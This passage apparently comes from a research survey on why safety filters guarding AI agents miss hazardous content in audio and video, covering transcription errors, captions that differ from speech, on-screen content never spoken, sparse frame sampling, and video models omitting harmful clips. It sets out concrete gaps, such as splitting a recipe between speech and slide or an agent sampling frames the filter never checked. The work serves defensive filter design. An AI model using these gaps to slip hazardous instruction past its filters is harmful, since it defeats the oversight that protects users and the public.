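Recognizers also invent text while people are talking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had annotators check the output of seven recognizers on 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls. The annotators found text that did not correspond to the sound in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips, depending on the recognizer. A developer should expect much lower rates in normal use, because the team picked clips on which the recognizers disagreed. Some inventions appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct, with a WER as low as 6.25%. The best detector the team tested on Whisper large-v3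 caught 58.5% of the transcripts with inventions, and only 53.9% of its alarms were correct.

Most of this invented text should have little effect on a hazard filter. On average, a recognizer's ten most common inventions, phrases like "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its total. An added phrase doesn't remove a technical term from the transcript unless the recognizer wrote it in place of real speech. An invented violent sentence might cause a false alarm, but at rates near 1% this would be a minor problem.

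To catch silent demonstrations, a developer might check the images of any video with an empty transcript. But if the speech recognizer fills the silence with "thank you" every few seconds, the transcript won't be empty and the video will skip the check. The developer can avoid this by using separate software to detect whether anyone is speaking.

### Captions that do not match the speech

A caption track from the uploader has a different weakness, because the uploader can write anything in it. Many mismatches are innocent, such as when the uploader pastes in a script that the speaker didn't follow, shortens sentences for readability, or edits the video without updating the captions. An uploader could also supply misleading captions on purpose. There seems to be no published measurement of how often any of this happens.

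When a filter checks the captions but the model receives the audio, a passage that the captions leave out can reach the model unchecked.

Comparing the captions with a fresh machine transcript would expose a caption track unrelated to the speech, but smaller mismatches are hard to detect. *Reading Between the Waves* (2026) compared Whisper large-v3's output with the transcripts supplied with a collection of YouTube videos and found a difference of 19.6%. Some of that may come from errors in the supplied transcripts. Barański and colleagues' annotators often found mistakes in the supposedly correct reference transcripts of the earnings calls. If a 20% difference can be normal, a developer cannot treat it as suspicious, and captions that omit two minutes of the pottery lecture would differ from the speech by only 4%. It is safer to run the filter on both texts and flag the recording if either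 triggers it.

### How a transcript differs from written prose

Even a perfect transcript is unusual input for a filter trained on articles and web pages. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) cites earlier research that language models learn mainly from written text and handle speech less well. Speakers hesitate, start again and leave sentences unfinished. In the customer-service calls studied in *Topic Matching in the Wild* (Rahbar, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 11.4% of utterances contained an accidentally repeated word and 24.2% contained a filler such as "uh" or "you know". Most of the transcripts had little punctuation. A prepared lecturer will speak more smoothly than a customer on the phone, but someone demonstrating a task while talking may not.

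Filters that match exact strings can miss numbers and formulas that were spoken aloud. A written glaze recipe contains "SiO2", the formula for silica. A potter who reads it aloud says "S I O two", and the transcript may contain "SIO 2", "s i o two" or something less recognizable. A firing temperature of 1,240 degrees may become "twelve forty", with no unit. A filter can convert some of these forms back, as Rahbar and colleagues' keyword system does for numbers and hyphens, but the developer has to anticipate the variants.

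Speakers also point at things instead of naming them. Someone watching can follow "Add this to that until it looks like the one here," but the transcript contains no noun that a filter could use. Even a transcript with a WER of zero has this problem, because the nouns were never spoken.

The length of lectures also makes them harder to filter. A written recipe gives its ingredients together, while a lecturer may introduce one in the fifth minute, another in the twentieth and the last in the fortieth. Suppose a filter splits the pottery lecture into twelve 500-word pieces and flags any piece with two listed terms. If each ingredient falls in a different piece, the lecture passes. Counting terms over the whole transcript solves this, but the filter will then flag more harmless lectures, because long transcripts are more likely to contain two listed terms by chance.

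Cutting the transcript where the subject changes would keep related material together, but it depends on good transcription. In *Reading Between the Waves*, a program that used text alone to find these boundaries lost 12.8 points of its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, when the word error rate reached 38%, while one that also used the sound lost 5.8 points. A large language model can avoid cutting because the 6,000 words easily fit in its context, so the difficulty mostly affects small, cheap classifiers.

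### Tests of classifiers on transcripts

The most direct evidence on transcription errors comes from the detection of toxic speech, such as insults and threats. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, checked machine transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish clips and found mistakes in 21% of them. They corrected these by hand and ran three text classifiers on both versions. The corrections improved the results only marginally, so for this task the classifiers' own errors mattered far more than the transcription errors.

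Toxic speech, however, is easier to detect in transcripts than hazardous content. Insults are common words that appear often in recognizers' training data, and a single insult can be enough to identify a clip. A hazard filter has to find rarer words, which recognizers transcribe less accurately.

Training a classifier on imperfect transcripts may help. *AudioGuard* (2026) converted written training examples into synthetic speech and transcribed them again to introduce typical recognition errors. Adding these examples raised its text classifier's accuracy on spoken content from 91.7% to 94.8%. In an older experiment, reported in *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (2024), a classifier trained on correct text was better at judging whole clips, but one trained on machine transcripts found more of the hateful passages within them, with a recall of 40.26% versus 33.34%.

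Rahbar and colleagues tested a task closer to hazard filtering, which was deciding whether something a customer said was about a given topic, such as asking for a refund. The transcripts came from real calls at 11 companies and had a WER of 14.26%. Three people labelled each of 2,655 pairs of utterance and topic. The researchers compared a keyword list with language models that received either the same keywords or a one-sentence description of the topic.

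| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 85.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the keywords | 83.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, given a description | 88.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given a description | 86.6% | 82.9% |

When given a description of the topic, Gemini 3 Flash found about a third more of the relevant utterances than the keyword list did, and a slightly smaller share of its alarms were false. Flash-Lite costs about one cent for 1,000 of these short decisions, so cost isn't much of an obstacle. The experiment had no correct transcripts for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the keyword list's misses came from recognition errors. Many probably occurred because customers used other words.

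In other tasks, both the number of errors and which words they affect matter. Shapira and colleagues added several levels of noise to recordings and had language models summarize the transcripts, answer questions about them and classify utterances. The models tolerated some errors before their results got clearly worse. Correcting the names of people, places and things usually helped the most, while correcting verbs helped surprisingly little. This is discouraging for hazard filters, because speech recognizers tend to get the names of substances and organisms wrong.

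The harm from transcription errors can depend almost entirely on the quality of the speech recognizer. In *From Sound to Sense* (2026), a system had to find an object in a satellite image from a spoken description. It scored 81.0 with the correct text, 80.8 with transcripts from a strong recognizer trained on this kind of description, and 53.0 with transcripts from a weak one. The weak recognizer's errors fell mostly on words such as "upper-left" that distinguish similar objects. A developer might hope for a similar improvement from training a recognizer on the vocabulary of one hazard, although lectures vary much more than short descriptions of satellite images.

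None of these experiments involves a filter for chemical, biological or cyber hazards, and there seems to be no published test of such a filter on transcripts. A language model wrote the lecture transcripts in O'Brien and colleagues' training data, so they contained no recognition errors. The effect of real transcripts on a hazard filter's recall is therefore unknown. The toxicity results suggest a small loss, but the error rates on biotechnology terms suggest a larger one, especially for a blocklist.

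### Whether context can repair a garbled term

If a transcript about glazes mentions "Kay Olin clay", a capable language model will probably work out that the speaker said kaolin, a white clay used in pottery. A filter built on an equally capable model can work it out too. This is the strongest reason to doubt that transcription errors matter, because an error that the filter cannot repair would defeat the model as well.

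Experiments with correcting transcripts only partly support the premise. In *MedSpeak* (2026), a language model used a database of medical terms, their relationships and their pronunciation to correct transcripts of spoken medical questions. This reduced the word error rate from 7.72% to 2.99%. But the researchers had trained the model for this task, and a medical question contains plenty of clues about its subject.

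*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* tested a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the model corrected another system's transcript, the share of specialist terms in the text rose by 2.0 points without the audio and by 4.2 points with it. When it revised its own transcript without the audio, the share fell from 69.0% to 66.1% because it replaced rare words that had been correct. Context therefore restores some terms, but a developer who runs a text-only correction step before the filter could remove words the filter needs.

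However, a filter only has to recognize what the passage teaches, not restore the exact word, and the surrounding sentences may be enough for that. The argument largely holds if the filter and the model that reads the transcript are about equally capable.

In practice, the filter is often weaker than the agent. It has to check everything the agent fetches, so developers have good reason to use a blocklist or a small classifier, while the agent runs on the strongest model available. A blocklist cannot match "Kay Olin" in a transcript to kaolin. The gap is therefore wider where the agent is stronger than the filter, and widest where the agent also processes the audio directly, because errors in the filter's transcript then don't affect the agent.

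The model reading a transcript may also have the user's request, which a filter that gets only the transcript lacks. If a user asks how to prepare kaolin, the request contains the correct word, and the model can match it to the garbled version. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, a small guard model judged web pages better when it was also given the request, and this might help with garbled transcripts too.

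Removing knowledge from the weights could narrow the gap somewhat. A model trained on little or no text containing a technical term is less likely to recognize a distorted form of it, unless the user supplies the term or the agent looks it up. For the same reason, a developer should not build the filter on a copy of the model that lacks this knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested either effect.

Errors in quantities have the opposite result. If the recognizer turns "fifteen grams" into "fifty grams", the filter is as likely to flag the lecture as it would be with the correct number, because the subject of the passage is still clear. But the model that reads the transcript gets a wrong recipe, and the context often won't reveal the error.

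## What is shown on screen but never said

Even an error-free transcript leaves out unspoken content, which is information that viewers get from the picture but the speaker does not put into words.

If a lecturer holds up a jar labelled "kaolin" and says "add some of this", no speech recognizer can recover the name, because it was never spoken. Garbled terms are a different problem, since the spoken word is still in the audio and better software could recover it. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine an expert listening with closed eyes, who would catch a term that the software misheard but not the label on the jar.

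The definition applies to each piece of information separately, not to whole slides. If a lecturer reads out a heading but skips the table below it, only the table counts as unspoken.

### Four kinds of unspoken content

Text and numbers on a slide, label or caption are the easiest on-screen content for software to process. In a conference talk, Peng (2021) played a clip of a presenter who showed a graph and details of a study, including its 162 participants, without describing any of it. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into machine-readable text, could pass that number to a filter.

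Diagrams and board work carry much of their information in lines, arrows and positions. OCR may extract the words "battery", "switch" and "lamp" from a circuit diagram but not how the wires connect them. Handwriting on a board is also harder for OCR to read than print.

Hand movements usually come with no text. A blind knitter interviewed for *It's Kind of Context Dependent* (2024), a study of how blind and low-vision people use videos, had to search for narrators who explain their movements instead of saying "And then you go like this," which leaves the direction of the yarn only in the picture.

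A viewer can see what state something is in from the needle on a pressure gauge, the color of caramel when it is ready, or the texture of kneaded dough. OCR can sometimes read a digital display, but recognizing a color or a texture requires a model that processes images.

### How much of a talk goes unspoken

The most direct count of slide content that speakers leave unsaid comes from research on making talks accessible to blind people. In *Say It All*, Peng, Jang and colleagues (2021) took short segments from 90 recorded talks on YouTube, six for each combination of five academic fields and three settings. The segments contained 269 slides with 610 visual elements, such as headings, paragraphs, photographs and graphs. Two annotators rated how much of each element the speaker had put into words, on a five-point scale from none to complete.

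Speakers fully described only 28% of the elements on screen, partly described 45%, and never mentioned 27%. They described text much better than pictures.

| Setting | Text elements fully described | Images, diagrams and other media fully described |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 52% | 6% |
| Seminars | 34% | 12% |
| Classes | 42% | 13% |

Across all settings, this comes to about 41% of the text and 10% of the media. Natural science talks had the lowest share for text, at 33%. The low figure for pictures in TED talks is partly deliberate, because TED advises speakers that they don't need to describe the images on screen.

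For a filter, the 27% is more informative than the 72% that speakers did not fully describe, because a speaker who only half-describes a graph may still say its most important term, and having that term in the transcript can be enough to flag the talk. Many of the neglected elements, such as a visual joke or a picture of an article shown as a source, also had no teaching value.

But some of the habits that Peng and colleagues observed would hurt a filter. Some speakers explained a term without saying it, which would defeat a blocklist even if the speech recognizer made no mistakes. Speakers tended to give only the main point of crowded slides and tables, and a table is a natural place for quantities. They covered equations, quotations and headings completely more often than other text.

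Software can estimate the unspoken share of a slide's text by comparing words. *Investigating Correlations of Automatically Extracted Multimodal Features and Lecture Video Quality* (2020) uses this formula:

Coverage = (number of words both on the slide and in the speech) / (number of words on the slide)

Suppose a slide in the pottery lecture reads "feldspar 40, silica 30, whiting 20, kaolin 10", and the lecturer names the four ingredients without the amounts. If numbers count as words, the lecturer has said four of the slide's eight words, so coverage (the share of the slide's words that are spoken) is 50%, even though all the quantities are missing. Coverage is useful for finding slides that the speaker skipped, but like the word error rate, it gives every word the same weight, and it ignores pictures.

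### How loosely speech and figures match

A much larger collection documents the relation between speech and figures but includes no count of what speakers leave out. *Multimodal Lecture Presentations Dataset* (Lee, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) covers 334 YouTube lectures by ten speakers, 187 hours in total, on subjects including biology, anatomy, dentistry and machine learning. Paid annotators marked when each of 9,031 slides ended and drew boxes around 8,598 figures, which they labelled as photographs or other natural images (45.1%), diagrams (46.7%), tables (3.5%) or equations (4.6%). The researchers then corrected the boxes by hand. Software extracted the speech and the slide text.

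The average slide stayed on screen for 73 seconds and contained 29 written words, while the lecturer spoke 186. Lee and colleagues call the link between speech and figures "weak crossmodal alignment". A figure often relates to only part of what the lecturer says while it is on screen, and one stretch of speech can refer to several figures.

In a test of models from 2022, the best one placed the right stretch of speech for a given figure among its first ten choices 30% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing. Current models would probably do better. Students did far better on a smaller version of the task, with ten figures at a time. A good match means that the speech and the figure share a subject, but the speech may still lack the figure's details. For example, someone can match "this is the lower jaw" to a drawing of a jaw, although the sentence contains almost nothing of what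 the drawing shows.

A filter often needs to know only the subject of a slide. Anderer, Reich and Wölfel (2024), in *MaViLS, a Benchmark Dataset for Video-to-Slide Alignment*, matched lecture videos to their slides automatically. Text recognized in the video helped most, but transcripts alone were also useful. Lecturers usually talk about the subject of the slide on screen, so a transcript will often reveal that subject even when it lacks the slide's details.

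The lecture dataset offers little evidence about hands and appearances, because the team kept only videos with static slides, a visible mouse pointer, and no embedded videos, animations or whiteboards. It does show that OCR needs checking. The OCR text from 100 randomly chosen slides had a word error rate of 37.82%, more than twice the 17.1% for the speech. The OCR program was an older one, and a slide's layout can confuse software even when each word is legible.

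Al Farib, Meem and colleagues (2026) found text in 94.63% of 559 frames selected from three animated mathematics lectures, using a more recent system described in *Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Knowledge Graph Construction for Multi-Lecture Educational Reasoning*. They take this as a sign that the frames often contain material missing from the transcript. However, they did not compare the recognized text with the speech, so some of it may repeat what the narrator said.

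### Demonstrations with little or no speech

People learn from videos of someone doing a task as well as from talks, so talks are only part of the problem. For *YTCommentQA*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) collected 2,332 questions that viewers had posted under 2,004 how-to videos on YouTube, choosing ones to which someone had replied with a time in the video. Annotators watched the clip around that time without sound and decided whether it answered the question. Then they read the matching part of the transcript and decided again.

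| What a viewer needs to answer the question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Picture alone or transcript alone, either is enough | 32.2% |
| Only the picture | 29.0% |
| Only the transcript | 17.4% |
| Picture and transcript together | 7.5% |
| The clip does not answer it | 14.0% |

The picture was therefore necessary for 36.5% of all questions, or 42% of those that the clips could answer. Typical examples were how to take the top off a bottle and what model number was on a product's label.

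This probably overstates how much an average how-to video leaves unsaid. Viewers tend to ask about what the narrator failed to explain, and the narrator may have answered the question in another part of the video. Transcript errors could also have made a spoken answer look unspoken. Even so, Yang and colleagues provide the best available evidence that a how-to transcript often lacks a detail someone needs to do the task.

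Some demonstrations have no speech. A blind participant in *It's Kind of Context Dependent* described how-to videos with only background music and on-screen text, which to her were just music. *The YLI-MED Corpus* (2015), which documents a collection of online videos, mentions videos of woodworking projects that their makers had sped up and set to fast music. Of the videos in its event categories that had added music, 37% had lost all their original sound. In a set of cooking videos, *AVLnet* (2020) found 241 clips in which speech recognition detected no words.

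Other collections contain almost no silent material. In the instructional videos studied in *A Case Study on Combining ASR and Visual Features* (2019), only 1.6% of about 10,600 segments had no recognized speech, and people talked at nearly the pace of everyday conversation. The share of silent segments evidently depends on the kind of video and on how researchers gathered the collection, so none of these numbers applies to demonstrations in general. The 1.6% also excludes segments in which the cook talks without naming anything.

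### The pottery lecture with a perfect transcript

A perfect transcript of the pottery lecture would contain all 6,000 spoken words. OCR would add the slide's text if it received a frame where the slide was legible. The rest of the information is in the footage of the lecturer's hands.

| Part of the lesson | Perfect transcript | Added by OCR on the slides | Only in the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
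| Ingredients | All four names | The same names again | Nothing further |
| Quantities | Missing | 40, 30, 20 and 10 | Nothing further |
| Mixing technique | Missing | Nothing | The movements, their order and speed |
| When the glaze is ready | "Until it looks right" | Nothing | How thick and smooth it looks |

OCR makes the biggest difference to a text filter here. The transcript alone provides only the names of four common materials. Adding the slide text gives the filter a complete list of ingredients and amounts, which is much better evidence that the lecture teaches a recipe.

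The filter can reach that decision without the other two rows, although someone making the glaze might need them. Hand movements therefore matter most to a filter when the recording offers little else. If the same potter demonstrated the mixing in silence, without slides, the transcript and the OCR output would both be empty, and any useful evidence would have to come from the metadata or from a model that examines the pictures.

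OCR errors also matter less than readers might expect from the 37.82% figure. As with misheard quantities, a wrong number leaves the list recognizable as a recipe. A misread name is more serious, but the speech in this lecture contains the same names, so the filter may still find the correct name in the transcript.

### When speech and slide are harmless apart

Suppose the slide in the pottery lecture leaves out the ingredient names. It shows four colored dots labeled 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the lecturer says which color stands for which ingredient. The transcript now lists common materials without amounts, and the slide text is just four numbers. A filter that checks the transcript and the slide separately will pass both. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but the transcript and slide together give the recipe.

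Making the separate checks on speech and slides stricter would only block much of ordinary teaching, so the filter has to judge the two together. A model like Gemini can already combine them when it answers a question.

The amount of speech the filter receives with each slide also matters. Al Farib and colleagues give their model each selected frame with the speech from 15 seconds before it to 22 seconds after it. That window is sensible for extracting concepts from a lecture, but a filter using it would miss any ingredient the potter names outside it. The filter would need the whole transcript, with the slide text inserted where it appears.

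Research on summarization suggests that this arrangement helps models. Gigant, Guinaudeau and Dufaux (2025), in *Summarization of Multimodal Presentations with Vision-Language Models*, gave models 822 scientific talks in several forms, such as the transcript alone, the slides alone or the raw video. The summaries were best when each slide was placed before the speech that accompanied it. However, a summary needs only the main points, while a filter's decision may depend on a single number.

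The split also causes errors in models that receive both the speech and the images. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one viewer of a baking video asked for the measurements. The narrator gave some aloud and an on-screen note gave others, so the annotators decided that an answer required both. GPT-4 misclassified 85% of such questions when it worked from text summaries of the speech and the images. That model is long out of date, and the summaries may have left out the relevant detail. A filter that uses separate summaries of speech and images would run the same risk.

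Hateful videos provide real examples of harm that depends on the combination of images and sound. *MM-HSD* (2025) describes a video that could pass for documentary footage without its sound but is unambiguously hateful with it. The example comes from a collection of 1,083 videos introduced by *HateMM* (2023), which found that classifiers using text, sound and pictures together did better than those using only one.

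A complete split is probably less common with hazardous material than with glazes. The names of dangerous substances are rarer than "silica", and a lecturer who discusses them for 50 minutes will usually say enough to reveal the subject. The difficult cases are lectures where everything the speaker says would also be ordinary in harmless teaching. These can arise without any intent to evade a filter, because presenters routinely put amounts on a slide while talking about something else.

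### How often the hazard is only in the picture

There seems to be no published study of how often hazardous content in real recordings is only visual. The closest substitute is *MultiHateClip* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a study of hateful and offensive videos. Its annotators examined 1,000 short English clips from YouTube and 1,000 Chinese clips from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. For each clip they judged hateful or offensive, they recorded whether text (including titles and transcripts), sound or pictures contributed to the harm.

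| What contributed to the harm | English clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 12 (3.6%) | 6 (1.9%) |
| Sound, with or without pictures, but no text | 5 (1.5%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Text only | 109 (32.2%) | 57 (17.7%) |
| Text together with sound, pictures or both | 212 (62.7%) | 258 (80.1%) |
| Total | 338 | 322 |

Text contributed in 95% of the English cases and 98% of the Chinese ones, which is encouraging for text filters. But the annotators didn't record whether the text was sufficient on its own, and in the largest group it may have been unremarkable without the pictures.

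Wang and colleagues' search method also favors text. They searched for 80 terms in each language, then had a language model pick likely candidates from the titles and transcripts. A silent clip with a neutral title had little chance of being included, so the figures for pictures alone are probably too low. Another collection, *DeHate*, has similar labels for 6,689 videos, but it also concerns hate.

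Checking whether a video has sound cannot fill the gap, because the sound may not describe what is on screen. Characters may be talking about dinner during a violent scene, for example. According to *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), 95.7% of 799 test clips, mostly from films, contained speech or sounds other than music. The share was almost the same for violent clips (96.0%) and normal ones (95.3%).

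Technical hazards could depend on visuals more or less than hate does. Insults are mostly verbal, while techniques are often shown by hand, so more of a technical demonstration may be visual. But someone teaching a procedure has a reason to name it. The how-to and hate figures also measure different things. In the how-to study, the picture alone held the answer to 29% of viewers' questions about details, while only 2% to 4% of the hateful or offensive clips were harmful because of the pictures alone. If hazardous recordings resemble both, their transcripts will usually reveal the subject but often lack the details. A filter that blocks whole subjects would then miss few recordings for this reason. A filter that must allow general lectures and block only practical instructions would miss more, because the details that distinguish the two may be missing from the transcript.

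## What sampled frames miss and video models leave out

To check slides and hand movements, a filter needs a model that takes images. Such a model usually processes compressed versions of a sample of the video's frames, so its answer can leave out things that anyone watching would notice.

### From video to answer

Before a video-language model answers a question about a recording, software picks some still frames from it. A visual encoder, a network trained to connect images with descriptions of them, converts each frame into a grid of tokens, one for each patch of the picture. Most models then merge neighboring tokens to save space. A language model receives the resulting tokens along with the user's question and writes the answer.

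Developers merge tokens because a language model can take in only a limited number at once:

N × P + L ≤ B

N is the number of frames, P the number of tokens per frame, L the number of tokens in the question and any other text, and B the token limit. Because the limit is fixed, more frames mean fewer tokens for each one. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reduces a grid of 14 by 14 tokens to 7 by 7, which leaves 49 of the original 196. In the paper's list of open models, one keeps 16 tokens per frame and another only two. If a slide contains a small table, a single token may have to represent several rows of numbers, and the model may not be able to tell 30 from 80 even though it received the frame.

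### The odds of catching a slide

When the frames are evenly spaced, the chance that at least one of them falls within a given segment of the video is

P = min(1, d / i)

where d is the length of the segment and i the interval between frames. The formula assumes that the segment is equally likely to begin at any point between two frames. In the pottery lecture, the slide with the quantities is on screen for 40 of 3,000 seconds. Sixteen frames would be 187.5 seconds apart, so the chance of catching the slide is 40 / 187.5, or about 21%.

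The table also gives the odds for the three seconds when the potter lifts the stirring stick to show how thickly the glaze runs off it.

| Frames from the lecture | Interval | Chance of catching the slide | Chance of catching the three-second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 187.5 seconds | 21% | 2% |
| 32 | 93.8 seconds | 43% | 3% |
| 64 | 46.9 seconds | 85% | 6% |
| 128 | 23.4 seconds | 100% | 13% |
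| 3,000 | 1 second | 100% | 100% |

At one frame per second, Gemini's default, the model processes 3,000 frames, about 40 of which show the slide. Sampling one frame every 40 seconds, or 75 in total, would always capture that slide. In the lecture collection that Lee and colleagues assembled, the average slide stayed up for 73 seconds, so a few hundred frames should cover nearly every slide in a typical lecture. Reliably capturing the three-second moment takes 1,000 frames.

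The odds depend on the length of the video as well as the number of frames. Sixteen frames from a five-minute video are less than 19 seconds apart, so at least one would always show a slide that stays on screen for 40 seconds. With the same settings, a filter can therefore do well on short clips and fail on lectures. *Video Panels for Long Video Understanding* (2025) gives an example in which a model had to say what someone does after feeding ducks and riding a bike. The few frames it received showed the ducks but not the bike.

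Running the same check again doesn't help if the software always picks the same frames. *Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding* (2025) draws several random sets of frames instead, so that a moment missing from one set may appear in another. Five random sets of 16 frames would catch the pottery slide about 66% of the time. Eighty evenly spaced frames would always catch it, so even spacing is the better choice for a developer who can process 80 frames from the start.

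### Harmful clips that models failed to report

Sampling a harmful frame is only useful if the model then reports what is in it. Cao and colleagues tested this on five open models. They added clips of violence, crime or pornography, all clearly visible to people, to 200 ordinary videos and asked each model whether the video contained that kind of material. The omission rate is the share of altered videos for which the model answered no. The harmful clip appeared briefly in one version of the test and stayed visible throughout the video in two others. The table gives the average omission rate for the five models.

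| Harmful clip | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown briefly | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Visible throughout, version A | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Visible throughout, version B | 93% | 82% | 93% |

The lowest omission rate for any single model and category was 41%. Cao and colleagues were concerned about people who rely on a model's summary to warn them about a video, but they measured answers to a direct question. Models asked only for a summary could omit violence even more often, because they aren't asked about it directly.

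A correct "yes" often didn't show that a model had identified the material. Cao and colleagues asked some of the models that had noticed it when it appeared, where on the screen it was, and what it showed. In the examples they print, the models got every time range wrong, and in one case placed the scene 102 minutes into a video lasting less than three minutes. The descriptions often matched a harmless part of the original video. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) criticizes existing tests on related grounds, saying they check whether a model flags a harmful video but not whether it understands why the video is harmful.

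These omission rates don't measure how many harmful videos a filter would miss in normal use. The researchers designed the videos to expose weaknesses, and the added clips were unrelated to the rest of the footage. A real lecture on a hazardous subject usually spends much longer on it than the length of an added clip. All five models were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, and most models of this kind used between 8 and 32 frames. Violence and pornography also differ from technical instruction, which may look ordinary to someone without the relevant training.

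Cao and colleagues left commercial models to later work but suspected that these models would have the same weaknesses, partly because Gemini 1.5 Pro had used 16 frames per video. At Google's current default rate, Gemini would sample nearly 190 times as many frames from the pottery lecture, so the sampling part of their argument no longer holds for Gemini.

### Why visible content gets lost

Cao and colleagues name three causes of the omissions: too few frames, too few tokens per frame, and too little use of the visual information once the language model combines it with text. Sampling too few frames can explain the omissions only when the clip was brief. The models still missed most cases when the clip was visible throughout, even though every frame contained some of it.

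To test the last cause, the team compared one of the models, LLaVA-Video-7B, with its visual encoder alone, using 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos for each category. The two did about equally well on harmless videos, but the encoder was clearly more accurate on harmful ones. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the harmful content that the full model lost or didn't use when it produced an answer.

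Cao and colleagues attribute the loss to how the language model combines images with text. They may be right, but the model also merges tokens after encoding, so compression could account for some of the difference.

A follow-up study by an overlapping team, *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested compression separately, using only videos that a model had already failed to flag. With compression on and one of two image-cleaning tools running, the models caught 4.8% of videos with harmful material in every frame. With compression off, they caught 11.0%. One model improved by 28 percentage points on pornography, while two others barely improved. Compression is evidently part of the problem, but the models still missed almost nine in ten of these videos without it.

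The same study compared eleven tools that clean up manipulated images before a model processes them. The choice of tool explained 3.1% of the variation in detection rates, while the choice of video model explained 25.4%. This is unsurprising because a cleaning tool cannot restore a frame that the software never picked or a detail that the model later discards. Detection was generally better for pornography, which a model can often recognize from a single frame, than for violence or crime, where the sequence of events matters more. A technical demonstration is probably closer to violence or crime in this respect.

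### Tests of more recent models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the omission study on current commercial models, but three studies from 2026 cover parts of the question.

The most reassuring study, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), used ordinary harmful videos. It compared models' verdicts on 300 videos with those of two human annotators. A Gemini model flagged 34% of the harmful videos when it received only text, 52% when it received frames, and 58% when it received the video itself. The share of its flags that were correct was 49%, 68% and 59% respectively. Adding pictures helped, and the model did much better than the omission study might suggest. But even with the full video it missed about two in five harmful videos, and TikTok videos are typically much shorter than lectures.

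Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, tested more than 30 models on a harder kind of video, whose parts are harmful only in combination. Most of the videos were short and computer-generated. In a sample of the harmful videos, people judged over 96% to be harmful when they watched them in full, but fewer than 5% when they saw only the separate parts. The table gives the share of harmful videos without sound that three commercial models both detected and explained correctly.

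| Model | General request to check for harm | Request with a list of harm categories and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% |

The models rarely flagged harmless videos, so a developer could make them flag more readily without causing many false alarms at first. Results on real social media videos were similar. When given the list of categories, Gemini detected 35% of the videos whose harm was in the pictures and 36% of those that combined pictures and sound.

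In a separate test of three models, going from 8 to 64 frames changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points, and resolutions above 480 lines brought no improvement. The models received the relevant scenes but failed to connect them. Special training raised the detection rate of the strongest models the team trained by more than 60 points. The test included few if any technical lessons, and much of its material depends on analogy or insinuation. Gemini did better in the categories closest to practical instruction, scoring 50% for illegal activities and 60% for risky ones when it had the list.

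*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on brief, harmless events, most lasting no more than a second, such as an object falling or a button flashing on a screen. It has 1,000 questions, each about a different video. People answered 84.3% of a sample correctly, while the best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%. At one frame per second, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. A model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it picked the right answer every time the researchers shuffled the options, which they did four times for a question with four options.

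Raising the frame rate increased Gemini's accuracy to 38.3% at five frames per second, but accuracy slipped to 36.6% at sixteen. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved only from 24.1% at one frame per second to 25.7% at sixteen. For 300 of the questions, annotators checked whether the frames the open models had received at eight frames per second were sufficient to answer them. They judged the frames sufficient for at least 278 questions for each model, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

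These results have little bearing on slides, which stay still for much longer than a second. They are more relevant to hand movements, whose direction, speed or number of repetitions may be part of the lesson. Counting was the hardest task for most models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 19.7% of the counting questions right at one frame per second. Gemini's accuracy fell from 41% on videos of five to ten seconds to 5% on those longer than three minutes, although the test contains few videos of that length. All the commercial models in the last two studies have newer versions, which may do better.

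### When the agent looks more closely than the filter

A filter that checks only a summary of a video will miss any harmful part the summary leaves out. If the agent works from the same summary, it won't see that part either. The omission creates a gap in coverage when the agent examines the video more closely than the filter did.

For the pottery slide, the sampling formula gives the chance that the agent receives the slide without the filter having checked it:

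| Frames the filter checks | Frames the agent receives | Chance that only the agent gets the slide |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The same 16 | 0% |
| 16 | Another 16, with a separate random starting point | 17% |
| 16 | One per second | 79% |
| 64 | One per second | 15% |
| 75 or more | One per second | 0% |

It is safest for the filter to check exactly the frames the agent will receive, at the same resolution. Even a filter that checks very few frames is then at least as likely as the agent to receive the slide. The 0% in the last row shows only that the filter received the slide, not that it could read the numbers.

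The filter and the agent can get different results from the same frames because they have different tasks. The filter has to decide whether anything in the video is hazardous, while the agent may be looking for the amount of kaolin. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini detected more than twice as many harmful videos in the same set when the request listed what to look for. The information must therefore already have been available to the model in many of the videos it missed under the general request. The encoder comparison in the omission study supports the same conclusion. A "no" from the filter is thus weak evidence that the agent cannot use what is in the frames.

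However, when Cao and colleagues asked models for details of clips the models had noticed, the answers were mostly wrong, so those models could hardly have passed on a procedure. Nobody seems to have run the more informative test of asking a model specific questions about the content it overlooked in videos it failed to flag. If the model could answer them, its omissions would offer no protection.

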